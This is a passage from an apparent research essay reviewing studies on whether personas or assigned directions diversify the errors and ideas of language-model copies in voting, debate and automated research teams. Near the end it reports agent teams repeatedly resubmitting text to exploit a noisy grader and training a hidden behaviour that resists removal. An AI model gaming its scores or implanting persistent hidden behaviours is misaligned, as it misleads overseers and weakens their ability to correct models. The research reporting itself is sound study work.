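The objection is weaker where nobody yet knows the right answer. Philosophers haven't settled what makes someone the same person over time, so a team that gives every specialist in biology the same view loses arguments it might need. In the medication scenario, it is sensible for one person to consult a regulator, but if nearly every member of a team checks the same official source, a mistake in that source will mislead nearly all of them. A member who asked patients what had happened to them might find the mistake.

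The close link between the two reflection tests may be the most relevant result for a research team. If a prompt mainly makes a persona more or less careful overall, a less careful persona will miss everything the careful one misses, and more. In Hong and Page's simulation, this would be like adding an agent that has only two of another agent's three steps. Its score would differ, but it could never improve on a solution where the other agent was stuck. Matching total scores can't prove that the personas fail in this way, because two personas with the same total may have missed different puzzles. The less careful persona would help the team only if it solved some problem that the careful one gets wrong, and a comparison with the general public doesn't test for that.

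## Whether personas make different mistakes

To find out whether personas fail on different questions, researchers first need to know how often copies of the model without personas fail on the same ones. They can then compare how much this overlap changes when they add personas and when they replace some copies with a different model.

### Copies without personas

Fortuna and Bertalanič repeatedly sampled their 13 models, in teams of up to 30 copies with identical prompts. On the Fermi problems, the bias that a model's copies shared on each question made up about 87 per cent of the squared error, so averaging their answers reduced the error by only about 6 per cent. Without the 144 of 529 problems for which the answer key looked doubtful, the shared bias still made up 82 per cent.

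On questions with one right answer, ρ ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 across the models, which makes thirty copies worth between 1.07 and 1.53 independent ones. Fortuna and Bertalanič show that when an answer can only be right or wrong, voting among many copies can't change accuracy by more than

2p̄(1 − p̄)(1 − ρ)

where p̄ is the average accuracy of one copy. With p̄ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.8, the limit is ten percentage points, and real teams gained much less than their limits allowed. Voting helped most with the two models that reasoned before answering. Their average ρ was 0.66, against 0.81 for the others, and thirty copies scored 7.2 and 2.8 points more than one. No other model gained more than a point. AI companies would use reasoning models for research, so the higher correlations may exaggerate the problem.

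Same-model juries, which judge other models' answers, show a similar range. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports a ρ of 0.94 to 0.97 for juries built from Qwen3 models and about 0.7 for juries built from MiniMax models.

Making errors less correlated doesn't always improve a vote. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature of one Qwen model, the error correlation ρ fell, and the thirty copies more often produced at least one right answer. But the vote was no more accurate, because the extra variety was in wrong answers. Personas could have the same effect.

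*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026), a second study of Fermi problems, analysed 2.5 million answers from 15 models, the largest with 72 billion weights. For the median model, combining the answers of thirty copies gave an error only 1.7 per cent lower than that of one copy. All the models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, with the switch typically at about two million. This tendency explained only about a sixth of the shared error. Most of the rest was specific to the question, so a general instruction to guess higher or lower wouldn't remove it.

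### Personas compared with different models

The most useful experiment for separating the two kinds of variety comes from Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*. They used three small models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and seven benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. The benchmarks covered school mathematics, science, formal logic, medicine, common misconceptions and everyday common sense. Teams had between 2 and 16 members and came in four kinds:

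- All members ran on one model with the same default prompt.
- All members ran on one model, but each had a different persona, such as "You are an expert mathematician" or "You are a careful logician".
- Members ran on different models with the same default prompt.
- Members ran on different models and had different personas.

The researchers averaged the results for the two kinds of single-model team over the three models. Each team either voted, with members answering independently, or debated for four rounds before giving a final answer. The table shows how many members each kind of team needed to match sixteen identical copies, and the best average accuracy it reached at any size.

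| | Members needed, voting | Best accuracy, voting | Members needed, debate | Best accuracy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no personas | 16 | 65.5% | 16 | 65.5% |
| One model, personas | 8 | 66.0% | 12 | 66.1% |
| Mixed models, no personas | 4 | 71.5% | 4 | 71.3% |
| Mixed models, personas | 2 | 76.9% | 2 | 77.4% |

With voting, eight copies with personas scored 65.44 per cent, against 65.34 for sixteen without. Personas therefore seem to halve the number of copies a team needs, but this overstates their effect. Identical copies stopped improving at about four members, so even a very small gain was enough to match sixteen of them. It is fairer to compare the best accuracy each method reached with voting, which personas raised by half a point and mixing models raised by six points.

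Personas were much more useful in mixed teams, where they added more than five points, possibly because votes in those teams are closer. A few changed votes make no difference if fourteen of sixteen identical copies choose the same wrong answer, but they could decide the result when the models split more evenly. In mixed teams of sixteen, the gain ranged from 1.3 points on medical questions to 9.5 on WinoGrande, a test of common sense.

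The figure of two members for the most varied teams also needs some caution. When two voters disagree, there is no majority, so the team's score depends on how the researchers break ties.

### Different wording and different errors

Yang and colleagues think that teams improve when they have more "effective channels", meaning independent sources of evidence about the answer. In their theory, each channel has a probability α of revealing any piece of evidence that is still missing. After K channels, the share of the original uncertainty that remains is, on average, at most

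(1 − α)^K

If α is 0.5, three channels leave at most an eighth of the uncertainty, but sixteen copies that reason in the same way count as little more than one channel.

The researchers estimated the number of channels from the text that the members wrote. An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, processed each member's full reasoning. They then compared every pair of texts, arranged the similarity scores in a square matrix and divided the matrix by the sum of its diagonal. If λⱼ are the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix, the estimate is

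K* = 2^H, where H = −Σⱼ λⱼ log₂ λⱼ

K* is 1 if all the texts point in the same direction and equals the number of texts if they have nothing in common. For two texts with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. A similarity of 0.9 gives eigenvalues of 0.95 and 0.05, so K* is about 1.22.

On ARC, a set of school science questions, personas increased this count more than different models did, but they improved accuracy less:

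| Voting teams on ARC | Effective channels (K*) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no personas | 1.201 | 81.3% |
| One model, personas | 1.349 | 81.5% |
| Mixed models, no personas | 1.245 | 83.8% |
| Mixed models, personas | 1.521 | 87.5% |

Personas raised the count by about 0.15 and accuracy by 0.2 points. Mixing models raised the count by only 0.04 but raised accuracy by 2.5 points. In debates, personas again raised the count by about 0.15, while accuracy fell by 0.7 points.

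The simplest explanation is that the personas changed the wording of the answers more than the mistakes in them. A simulated logician might number the premises and a simulated mathematician might use symbols, yet both could make the same false assumption. Their answers would still have different embeddings because the wording differs. Two different models, however, might explain their answers in similar language and still fail on different questions.

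But the result doesn't prove that personas changed only the wording. Two copies can use different methods and both reach the right answer, which raises the count without improving the vote. Their different methods can also fail for the same reason. Yang and colleagues compared the texts and scored the team answers, but they didn't measure how often two personas missed the same question. The theory doesn't settle this either, because the researchers estimated the number of channels but not α. It fits the ARC result if personas add channels with a low α, and also if different models add fewer channels with a higher α.

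Yang and colleagues tried to isolate useful variety by calculating K* separately for members with right and wrong answers. Across their experiments, a statistical model that used only team size and type explained 6 per cent of the variation in accuracy. Adding K* for the whole team raised this to 21 per cent, and adding K* for the correct members instead raised it to 39 per cent. They conclude that teams benefit from having several different routes to the right answer.

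The percentages support that conclusion less strongly than they appear to. The count for correct members can't exceed the number of correct members, so it partly measures the accuracy it is supposed to explain. On ARC, personas also increased this count more than mixing models did (to 1.32, compared with 1.22) but produced the smaller gain.

### A better prompt or a more varied team

Personas can also raise a team's score by improving each member's answers, as the Professor Smith prompt improved a single model's. None of the four kinds of team gave every member the same persona, so Yang and colleagues can't separate this effect from the effect of variety.

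When sixteen copies of a single model voted on formal logic questions, giving them personas raised the score by 5.6 points for Qwen and 11.9 for Llama, and lowered it by 0.8 for Mistral. The scores move in steps of 0.79 points, which implies a test of 126 questions, so Qwen got seven more right, Llama fifteen more, and Mistral one fewer. The personas included a logician and a mathematician, who suit a logic test unusually well.

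The average gain on logic was 5.6 points, which alone would have raised the average over seven equally weighted benchmarks by 0.8 points. That average rose by at most 0.7 points for teams of sixteen, so personas did not improve accuracy on the other six benchmarks taken together. This fits the earlier finding by Hu and colleagues that expert personas lowered scores on MMLU, the exam from which the logic questions come. An expert persona may help on one subject while lowering the score on the whole exam.

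Yang and colleagues also tried the logic questions on two small commercial models from OpenAI. Personas raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's votes by 8.7 points with two copies and 4.0 with sixteen. For GPT-5 mini, accuracy rose from 0 to 36 per cent with two copies and from 6 to 49 per cent with sixteen. Guessing among four options would score about 25 per cent, so the GPT-5 mini copies without personas were probably failing to give their answers in the required form. The persona prompts may mainly have fixed that.

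In their second study, Fortuna and Bertalanič varied the method in the prompt without assigning characters. They gave each member of a five-model team a different template for breaking a Fermi problem into parts. The team's error fell by 4.6 per cent, and the shared part of the error fell too. This was the most promising of the six prompt changes they tested, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant once they corrected for running six tests.

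They also altered the internal activity of a small Qwen model to push its copies towards contrasting strategies, such as working from the whole to the parts or the reverse. This changed the answers by more than the normal variation between runs, but it didn't reduce the team's error. The trial used one model and 150 problems, so it is weak evidence about strategies in general, but it does show that copies can reach different answers without the team becoming more accurate.

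Researchers often run the same language-model judge with several prompts, which allows another comparison between changing the prompt and changing the model. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 combinations of model and prompt on product data for online shops. The average error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. A hundred judges with a correlation of 0.53 are equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges, and a hundred with a correlation of 0.34 to about 2.9. A new prompt therefore added less independence than a new model family, though neither added much.

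Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, got less consistent results. They had five small models judge pairs of answers under two prompts, one to pick the better answer and one to rate both answers before comparing them. On one dataset, the correlation between a model's errors under its two prompts was 0.08 lower than the correlation between different models' errors. On another, it was 0.19 higher.

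The first of these results is the best evidence in this group that changing the prompt can make one model's errors less correlated, as well as changing the model can. However, the judges were weak. On a sample of the same dataset, all ten averaged 63 per cent accuracy on a choice between two answers, and the five that simply picked an answer averaged 66 per cent. The rating prompt evidently made the judges less accurate, and random mistakes would lower the correlation without giving the team any new insight.

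### Letting copies argue

Debate could improve the answer when personas make different mistakes, because one persona might notice another's. If they all make the same mistake, they are more likely to confirm it.

Revising can help even when the number of other copies hardly matters. In their first study, Fortuna and Bertalanič let copies see one another's answers to school mathematics problems and revise their own. Accuracy rose by 26.5 points when a copy saw answers from one other copy and by 26.6 when it saw answers from twenty-nine. Most of the models had to give their first answer before their reasons, so much of the improvement probably came from the chance to reason before answering again. A copy working alone gained 12.4 points when it could write five times as much text.

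On Fermi problems, the copies in the second study came to agree without becoming much more accurate. After two rounds of revision in teams of five, the spread of the estimates had fallen by 93 per cent, but the shared error was almost unchanged. For 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five copies gave exactly the same final estimate on half the problems or more. The team's error was only 2.1 per cent lower than that of one copy, although the team used fifteen times as much computation.

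In another set of runs, copies that revised their answers without seeing any others improved at least as much as copies that saw other answers. Because of a software fault, some copies saw incorrect versions of other team members' answers, but excluding those teams didn't change the results for teams of identical models.

These copies had no personas, so we can't tell from their debates what a stubborn logician and a stubborn physicist would do. But in experiments by Yang and colleagues, a single-model team with personas needed twelve members to match sixteen identical copies by debate and only eight by voting, so personas did not make debate more useful than voting.

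### Different models also err together

Different models make many of the same mistakes, so it would be unfair to compare personas with perfectly independent workers. The models learn from overlapping text, and their developers use similar methods. Fortuna and Bertalanič cite two 2025 studies, one led by Elliot Kim and the other by Shashwat Goel, which found that errors are correlated across models, and more strongly among more capable ones. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's own Fermi data, two different models' average errors on each question had a correlation of about 0.65, after they limited the influence of extreme cases.

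Hossain and colleagues give the clearest figures for leading commercial models. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right between 91 and 93 per cent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Three Gemini models, all from Google, had a lower correlation of 0.42.

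Five small open models were less accurate, at 66 per cent, and their mistakes had a correlation of only 0.20. Using models from different companies may therefore do little to make their mistakes less correlated when the models are equally strong. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.07 between the mistakes of a leading model and those of a small one.

The high correlation among accurate judges could partly come from mistakes in the answer key. Suppose 4 per cent of the answers in the key are wrong, and each judge independently makes a real mistake on 4 per cent of the pairs. Each judge would appear to be about 92 per cent accurate, and the measured error correlation would be about 0.46, even though their real mistakes were unrelated. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly reversing up to 10 per cent of the labels hardly changed the correlation among their small judges.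 But small judges make many more mistakes of their own, so this check is weaker evidence about the leading models.

Other panels give similar results. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent ones on each of three datasets, and that the first five supplied 90 per cent of the available independence. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a panel of three of the stronger language models rechecked questions on which Jev, a cheaper judging system, had confidently disagreed with the answer key. The panel gave Jev's answer on 82 of 83 questions. The key may have been wrong on some of them, since the test included only questions where Jev disagreed with it.

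Changing the model is therefore an imperfect way to get independent errors. Mixed teams still did much better than persona teams in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, but those teams used small models, and Hossain and colleagues found lower error correlations among small models. Mixing today's strongest models might help less.

### When a mixed team beats its best member

A mixture of models often fails to beat its strongest member, even when it beats the average one. In the first study by Fortuna and Bertalanič, the best team of five models reached 83.2 per cent by voting, far above its members' average of 61.0, but its strongest member scored 86.8 per cent alone. The error correlation between the members was only 0.37, but all votes counted equally, so the weaker models sometimes outvoted the strongest one.

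Fermi problems in the same study gave the opposite result. A team of five models of similar size had an average error of 1.45 orders of magnitude, compared with 1.80 for the best of them alone. Estimates that are too high and too low can cancel out, but two different wrong multiple-choice answers can't combine into a right one.

The second study was less favourable, even on Fermi problems. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried 4,928 mixtures of models, and none was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. A mixture of the five most evenly matched models had 6.6 per cent less error than the average for teams of copies of each of those models, but it wasn't significantly better than the team of copies of its best member. Among the five-model mixtures, a team's error depended almost entirely on the average accuracy of its members and hardly at all on how correlated their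 errors were, partly because the models in the study varied so widely in accuracy.

In Yang and colleagues' tests on formal logic, the mixed team's advantage depended on how the team reached its answer. With eight members, all with personas, the mixed team beat the best single-model team by 14 points in debate but by only 3 points in voting. With sixteen members, the mixed team did slightly worse in voting than sixteen Llama copies with personas. The main results don't show this because they compare a mixed team with the average of its models.

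A better way of combining answers can make a group of models more accurate than its best member. Douven asked 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to estimate the probability of events from a prediction market. He used 160 questions with known outcomes to fit a formula that gave each model its own weight, then tested it on 94 questions decided after all the models' training data ended. The formula was more accurate than every individual model. Together, the 21 judges in *SynthAVE* also outperformed the best single judge, even though they were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

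An advantage of personas is that they can all run on the strongest model available, so the team doesn't need weaker members to gain variety. Even a small reduction in shared errors could therefore be worthwhile, as long as the personas don't make the model less accurate. Weighting the personas' answers could also help if there were enough past questions to show which personas are most accurate on each kind of problem.

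### How far these tests apply to research

Most of these experiments used small open-weight models. Yang and colleagues relied mainly on models with seven or eight billion parameters, and the largest model in Fortuna and Bertalanič's two studies had 72 billion. Douven and Hossain and colleagues tested leading commercial models, but without personas. A stronger model might play a logician more skillfully, or the persona might have no effect on problems the model can already solve.

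The tasks were also short. A persona that makes no difference to one multiple-choice answer could still affect which paper a copy reads first, and over a week of work that choice could lead it to a different experiment. The persona's effect could also fade, since a copy may stop following it as its context fills with code and results. Tests with a single answer can't distinguish these cases.

A team with a verifier needs only one member to find the right answer, and pass@N measures how often that happens. Yang and colleagues reported results for votes and debates but not pass@N, so their personas may have found right answers that the rest of the team outvoted. Identical copies also find right answers that their teams outvote, so the results don't show whether personas would raise pass@N.

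## Whether personas widen the search for ideas

When copies of a model look for ideas, a bad suggestion wastes only the time it takes to reject it. Personas that add little to a vote could therefore still help a team if they lead copies to ideas that copies without personas rarely reach.

Without intervention, a language model repeats many of its ideas. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had a language model generate 4,000 research ideas, and only about 200 were left after they removed near-duplicates. Later work suggests that the problem persists and that at least one newer model repeats itself more.

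### Fitness products from 99 personas

Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, separate two reasons why a group might run short of ideas. The first is that its members start from the same knowledge. People usually know different things. Asked for a fitness product, a birdwatcher might suggest an app that plans hikes around migration seasons, while a software engineer might turn workouts into a game. A model learns from both kinds of people, but every copy of it draws on the same merged knowledge.

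The second reason is fixation, people's tendency to keep returning to their early ideas, which psychologists have studied for decades. Copies of a model can show a similar tendency because their earlier ideas stay in the context and make related ones more likely.

To measure both, the researchers asked 99 people to propose ten fitness products each, one at a time. They asked three groups of 99 copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to do the same. One group had no personas. Another had personas of well-known fitness entrepreneurs, such as the founder of the clothing company Lululemon. The third had ordinary personas drawn at random from a public collection, including an award-winning ink chemist and a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding.

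A language model then sorted every idea by the area of fitness it served, the psychological need it met and the form of the product. These three dimensions had 28 categories in total, which gave 810 possible combinations. Deng and colleagues preferred this to comparing embeddings, which are sensitive to wording. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had an embedding similarity of only 0.37, while a model's smart kettlebell and smart jump rope scored 0.71 because the model described both in the same way. Si, Yang and Hashimoto used embeddings to find duplicates, so they may have discarded some ideas that were different. Their figure of about 200 distinct ideas may therefore be somewhat too low.

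| | Combinations in all 990 ideas | Categories in ten first ideas | New categories per idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 208 | 14.3 | 1.02 |
| Copies without personas | 89 | 8.7 | 1.02 |
| Copies with entrepreneur personas | 164 | 12.3 | 0.99 |
| Copies with ordinary personas | 208 | 14.1 | 0.88 |

The middle column shows how far apart the members of a group of ten started, and the last column shows how quickly each member moved on to something new. Ordinary personas matched people's overall variety by starting in different places. Each persona then explored less than a copy of the model without a persona. For example, a retired politician persona might keep returning to ideas about libraries.

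Deng and colleagues tried to correct this by changing the procedure. They told copies to write ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more distinct from one another, and only then expand them into full ideas. In groups of 83 copies without personas, this raised the number of combinations from 85 to 152. Copies that used both the procedure and ordinary personas produced 240 combinations, compared with 196 for the same number of people. The procedure didn't help people, who produced 184 combinations when they used it. Part of the benefit may have come from writing all ten ideas at once, since adding the procedure to personas helped less when copies gave their ideas one at a time.

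This is some of the best evidence that personas can lead a model to ideas it would otherwise miss, because each group of copies had the same number of attempts. But Deng and colleagues measured only how varied the ideas were, not how useful, so a bad product in a new category counted as much as a good one.

They also repeated the experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model. Without personas, the first ideas from ten copies of the model now covered only 4.2 categories. Each idea belongs to three categories, so the minimum is 3, and the copies were suggesting almost the same product. Ordinary personas still increased the variety, but their first ideas were less varied than with GPT-4o and no longer clearly more varied than the entrepreneurs'.

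### Choosing personas that are far apart

If personas help by starting copies in different places, a team should choose them as a set. Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, compared several ways of doing this. They began with 997 personas and turned each description into an embedding, so that they could measure the distance d between any two. One method picks a representative set, with as many of the 997 as possible close to one of the chosen personas. Another picks the set S whose two closest members are as far apart as possible:

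choose S to maximise min d(p, p′), over all pairs of different personas p and p′ in S

A far-apart set consists mostly of the eccentrics that a representative set leaves out. The researchers also had a model repeatedly rewrite personas to be less like any of the others, then chose a far-apart set from the enlarged collection. They call these evolved personas.

Moon and colleagues tested sets of five personas on Gemma 4 31B, a Google model whose weights are public. In their main test, each persona suggested five uses for an everyday object such as a tin can. For comparison, five copies of the model without personas did the same. People sorted the uses into categories, and another language model rated them for creativity and usefulness on a scale from 1 to 5. Its ratings agreed only moderately with people's.

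Five random personas raised the creativity rating from 2.72 to 2.96, and five evolved personas raised it to 3.10. With the evolved personas, the number of categories per 25 uses rose from about 7 to about 11, while usefulness fell from 4.30 to 4.08. Replacing a representative set of personas with a set that was far apart made the responses more spread out in all twelve comparisons that kept everything else the same. Moon and colleagues conclude that the personas that best represent a population do not necessarily produce the widest range of ideas. This supports the view that a research team need not resemble the public.

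When Moon and colleagues used a prompt written to encourage creativity, without their evolved personas, the responses were about twice as spread out as with the personas, and the creativity rating was about 3.2. Adding the personas to this prompt raised the rating to 3.39 and the spread by a further 19 per cent, so the personas contributed something that the prompt did not. A team with time to try only one of the two would have gained more variety from the prompt but lost some usefulness. Usefulness was 3.38 when the researchers combined the two.

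Personas made less difference on a task with tighter rules, the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten nouns that are as unrelated to each other as possible. The model scored 89.13 without personas and 89.15 with random ones. A method that varied the way of reasoning instead of the persona scored 90.62, and adding evolved personas to it raised the score to 90.93.

Spread is also a poor measure of creativity. Moon and colleagues measured diversity and originality as distances between embeddings, and included gibberish personas as a control. Made-up words can increase these distances without producing more remote ideas, so the category counts and ratings are better evidence. They suggest that the evolved personas changed what the model proposed, but by less than the 79 per cent increase in spread implies.

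### Nine copies with different starting directions

Listing uses for a tin can doesn't require testing one use before suggesting the next. In research, a copy of a model may spend days on experiments, and each result can change what it tries next. The closest test of variety in ideas under those conditions is the April 2026 experiment by Wen and colleagues, who gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a research problem to work on in parallel.

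The problem was how to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model, the teacher, compared pairs of chatbot replies and said which was better. It made many mistakes. The strong model, the student, learned from those judgements, and the copies of Claude had to find training methods that would make the student more accurate than its teacher. Their score was the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

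score = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher were right 60 per cent of the time and a student trained on correct labels were right 80 per cent of the time, a student that reached 75 per cent would score 0.75. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best score was 0.23.

Each copy worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, where it could write code and train models. It could not see the correct labels, but it could submit the student's predictions to a server for scoring as often as it liked. The copies posted their findings on a shared forum and could download one another's code. Wen and colleagues let each copy decide which hypotheses to test and how.

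Anthropic ran two teams of nine model copies. In the first team, each copy received a different, deliberately vague direction. For example, one was to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, and another was to think about giving some training examples more weight than others. The copies in the second team had no assigned directions.

To track how varied the work was, Claude sorted every proposed idea into one of eleven families of methods. One was self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. Others included combining several models and filtering the training data. At each step, the researchers calculated the entropy of the families that the active copies were working in:

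H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of copies working in family i. H would be 0 if all nine copies were in the same family, about 0.76 bits if seven were using self-training and two were combining models, and about 3.17 bits if every copy were in a different family.

The team without directions soon concentrated on a few families of methods, especially self-training, and its entropy fell sharply. The team with directions kept working across a wider range and improved faster. It finished higher, with a score of 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. Anthropic says only that the team without directions reached almost three times the human score, or a little below 0.69.

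Those scores come from one team of each kind. Wen and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in the entropy by resampling copies within a team, which doesn't measure how much a second team with the same instructions would have differed. The copies also shared a forum, so the undirected team may have converged partly because one copy posted a good self-training result and the others followed it. Following it would be sensible for each copy, even if it left the team with too few approaches.

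The directions may have helped by giving the copies useful hints, as a good persona prompt can, as well as by separating them. If the suggestion to look at the strong model's internal activity was unusually good, nine copies that all received it might have done just as well, but the researchers didn't test this.

The best method did well on two other tasks, scoring 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code, which was still double the best human method's score on code. The second method tested scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's normal training system, it improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they applied it badly, but they also found that the copies tended to exploit features of the specific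 models and data the copies had worked with. A varied team can find more of those features without finding a method that works on other models or data.

### Directions and characters

Wen and colleagues gave the nine copies starting directions but no personas, so the experiment is evidence for starting directions. It would support personas only if assigning a character has the same effect.

A copy that is given a character has to decide what such a person would do. "You are a sceptical statistician" might lead one copy to check the teacher's labels. But if the model predicts that any competent researcher would try self-training first, the copy might do that instead and could simply write about it in a sceptical tone. "Find out which of the teacher's labels are wrong" makes this much less likely. It is also easier to check, because the team can see whether a copy has worked on the labels.

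Deng and colleagues describe a persona as a cue that moves the model to another part of its knowledge, and they say the person described need not be creative. For a fitness company, they suggest personas such as a rural user without access to a gym. The company could instead ask, without a character, for products that people can use without a gym. If this produced equally varied ideas, the persona would have worked because it gave the search a direction.

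A persona could still have an advantage over a direct instruction when nobody knows which directions are useful. Someone who writes "search the training data for mistakes" has already thought of looking there, whereas an ink chemist persona might lead the model to a comparison that no one on the team would have thought to request. Random personas are an easy way to look for such comparisons, although most will have nothing to do with the problem.

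### Who supplied the variety

In the April experiment, Anthropic's researchers gave the copies their directions. The copies did the detailed thinking, but people provided at least some of the variety among them. To automate the whole process, a company would need a model that could write equally good directions.

During development, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance. This led to much worse results than giving copies of Claude vague directions. Many of the ideas were again about self-training, and generating more ideas, checking them and having copies debate them only reduced the imbalance. Other ideas sounded reasonable but failed in practice, and the copies wasted effort on them when they could have changed direction after the first bad result.

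This discouraging result doesn't settle whether a model can write good directions. The pool differed from the successful directions both because Claude wrote it and because its ideas were specific. Specific ideas from a person might have led to just as much wasted effort. A fair comparison would give one team nine vague directions from a researcher and another nine vague directions from Claude.

There is some reason to expect Claude to do better in that comparison than the undirected team did. If nine copies choose alone and each has a 60 per cent chance of picking self-training, on average more than five will pick it. One copy writing a list of nine directions can avoid repeating self-training once it is on the list. Deng and colleagues got more variety in much the same way, by having a copy compare its ten titles and make them more distinct. In a later Anthropic study, a copy of Claude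 read the literature on each problem and divided the known methods into seven to ten families, any of which could have served as a direction.

A list of known families would spread copies over approaches that people have already published, and it might omit the one that everybody has missed. Researchers who write directions have the same problem, but they may draw on failed experiments and private conversations that aren't in the model's training data.

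### When human ideas made no difference

The later study's results are much less favourable to assigned starting points. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) used teams of five copies of Claude Opus 4.8. Each team tried to correct one of ten faults in a small language model, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). The score combined several benchmarks, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

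They also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety research to propose training methods, spending up to eight hours on each. This produced 30 ideas for seven of the faults. In 30 runs, the copies began with one of these ideas, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. The two sets of runs reached similar scores.

Another test more closely resembled the April experiment. The fault was a weakness to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. Seven teams received no human idea, seven received one idea that all five copies shared, and seven received a different idea for each copy. The teams with no human idea finished highest on average, but the differences were small enough that they could be due to chance.

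The five different ideas widened the search at first. Yueh-Han and colleagues sorted the methods into eight families and measured their entropy over eleven methods at a time. Entropy began at 1.9 bits in the teams with five ideas and 1.5 bits in the teams with one. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, roughly the entropy when ten of every eleven methods come from the same family.

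The August result rests on many more runs than the April one, which makes it the better evidence about whether different starting points raise the final score. But the studies differ in ways that could explain the disagreement:

- The April directions were vague, while the August copies received a full written proposal and had to implement it faithfully before changing it. Wen and colleagues had already found that vague directions worked better than specific ideas.
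- Every August team had access to a shared survey of earlier research, prepared by four other agents. Teams without a human idea therefore still had many approaches to choose from.
- The April directions kept the copies apart for most of the experiment, while the August ideas did so only briefly. The August study shows that a short burst of variety did not help, and it can't show what lasting variety would have done.

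The copies in August were also a newer model, which may have been better at choosing a direction for itself.

Convergence can be the right outcome when one family of methods works best. On two of the faults, copies that had mostly used one kind of training switched to another when it scored better. Across all ten faults, the teams reached about 80 per cent of their final score in the first quarter of the run and then improved slowly. Yueh-Han and colleagues link the early gains to exploration. However, the first improvements are the easiest in almost any search, and across the ten faults the variety of methods fell only slightly over a run.

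A person and a model that have read the same papers can settle on the same solution, so convergence does not have to come from shared weights. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods followed an approach from a 2023 paper. On deception, the best idea from a human researcher and the best method from the copies were both based on training the model to give the same honest answer with or without pressure.

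The researchers also found a way to get more unusual proposals from the copies without giving them characters or directions. In two extra runs, another model rejected any proposal it didn't find surprising enough. For sycophancy, the winning method's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64 out of 100, compared with 36 for the human ideas. For power-seeking, it rose from 42 to 66, compared with 41. The methods' scores were as good as before or better. In separate simulated conversations, however, the more novel method made the model much safer on power-seeking but less safe on sycophancy. Claude could produce unusual methods when its usual ones were rejected, but they were not reliably better.

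These experiments all used problems with a quick numerical score. Each August method trained for about half an hour, and the copies could try around 150 of them in a run. A team with that much feedback can recover from a poor starting point. Researchers who wait a year for a result, or who can't agree on what counts as success, may depend much more on where they begin.

### The same run twice

If copies with the same instructions tend to converge, separate teams might also repeat one another. Another research group reported in August 2026 that they did, after running teams of four to six Claude agents on open research tasks and then repeating some of the runs.

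In one task, the agents had to train a hidden behaviour into a model so firmly that further training wouldn't remove it. The first team reached the maximum score almost at once, so it invented harder tests and used them to improve its method. This surprised the researchers, who ran the task again with one fewer agent. The second team also decided the score was no longer useful, built harder tests and tried strategies equivalent to the first team's.

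The other repeated task was to write a persuasive blog post, which language models then scored. Both teams noticed that the scores varied by chance and began repeatedly submitting the same text in the hope of a lucky result. Both also examined the same testing software, calculated what share of its code Claude had written, and made this figure central to their arguments, though nobody had suggested it. The two runs used different Claude models, so changing to another model from the same company didn't prevent the repetition.

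Each of these tasks had only one repeat, and both runs of a task had nearly the same instructions and scoring. Two human teams with the same incentives might also have resubmitted their work to a noisy judge, but they would be less likely to choose the same obscure statistic.

After a restart cleared its context, one agent in the second blog-post run stopped resubmitting text and began collecting posts from an online research forum as new evidence. It had the same weights and no new persona. When it lost first place on the leaderboard, it went back to trying to raise its score.

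## Whether the variety is missing from the model or suppressed by training

Most experiments on personas use post-trained models. People who think personas supply genuine diversity can reply that these experiments test the Assistant, which Marks and colleagues describe as the single character that post-training favours, rather than the many characters the base model learned. A persona prompt has to work against that training, so its failures may reveal little about what the base model contains. Bhattacharyya and colleagues' results partly support this reply, since adding detail drew personas together less in the base version of a Qwen model than in the post-trained one.

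If the reply is right, developers might recover the variety through better prompts or different training, but better prompts can't help if the base model never learned that variety.

### How preference training favours typical answers

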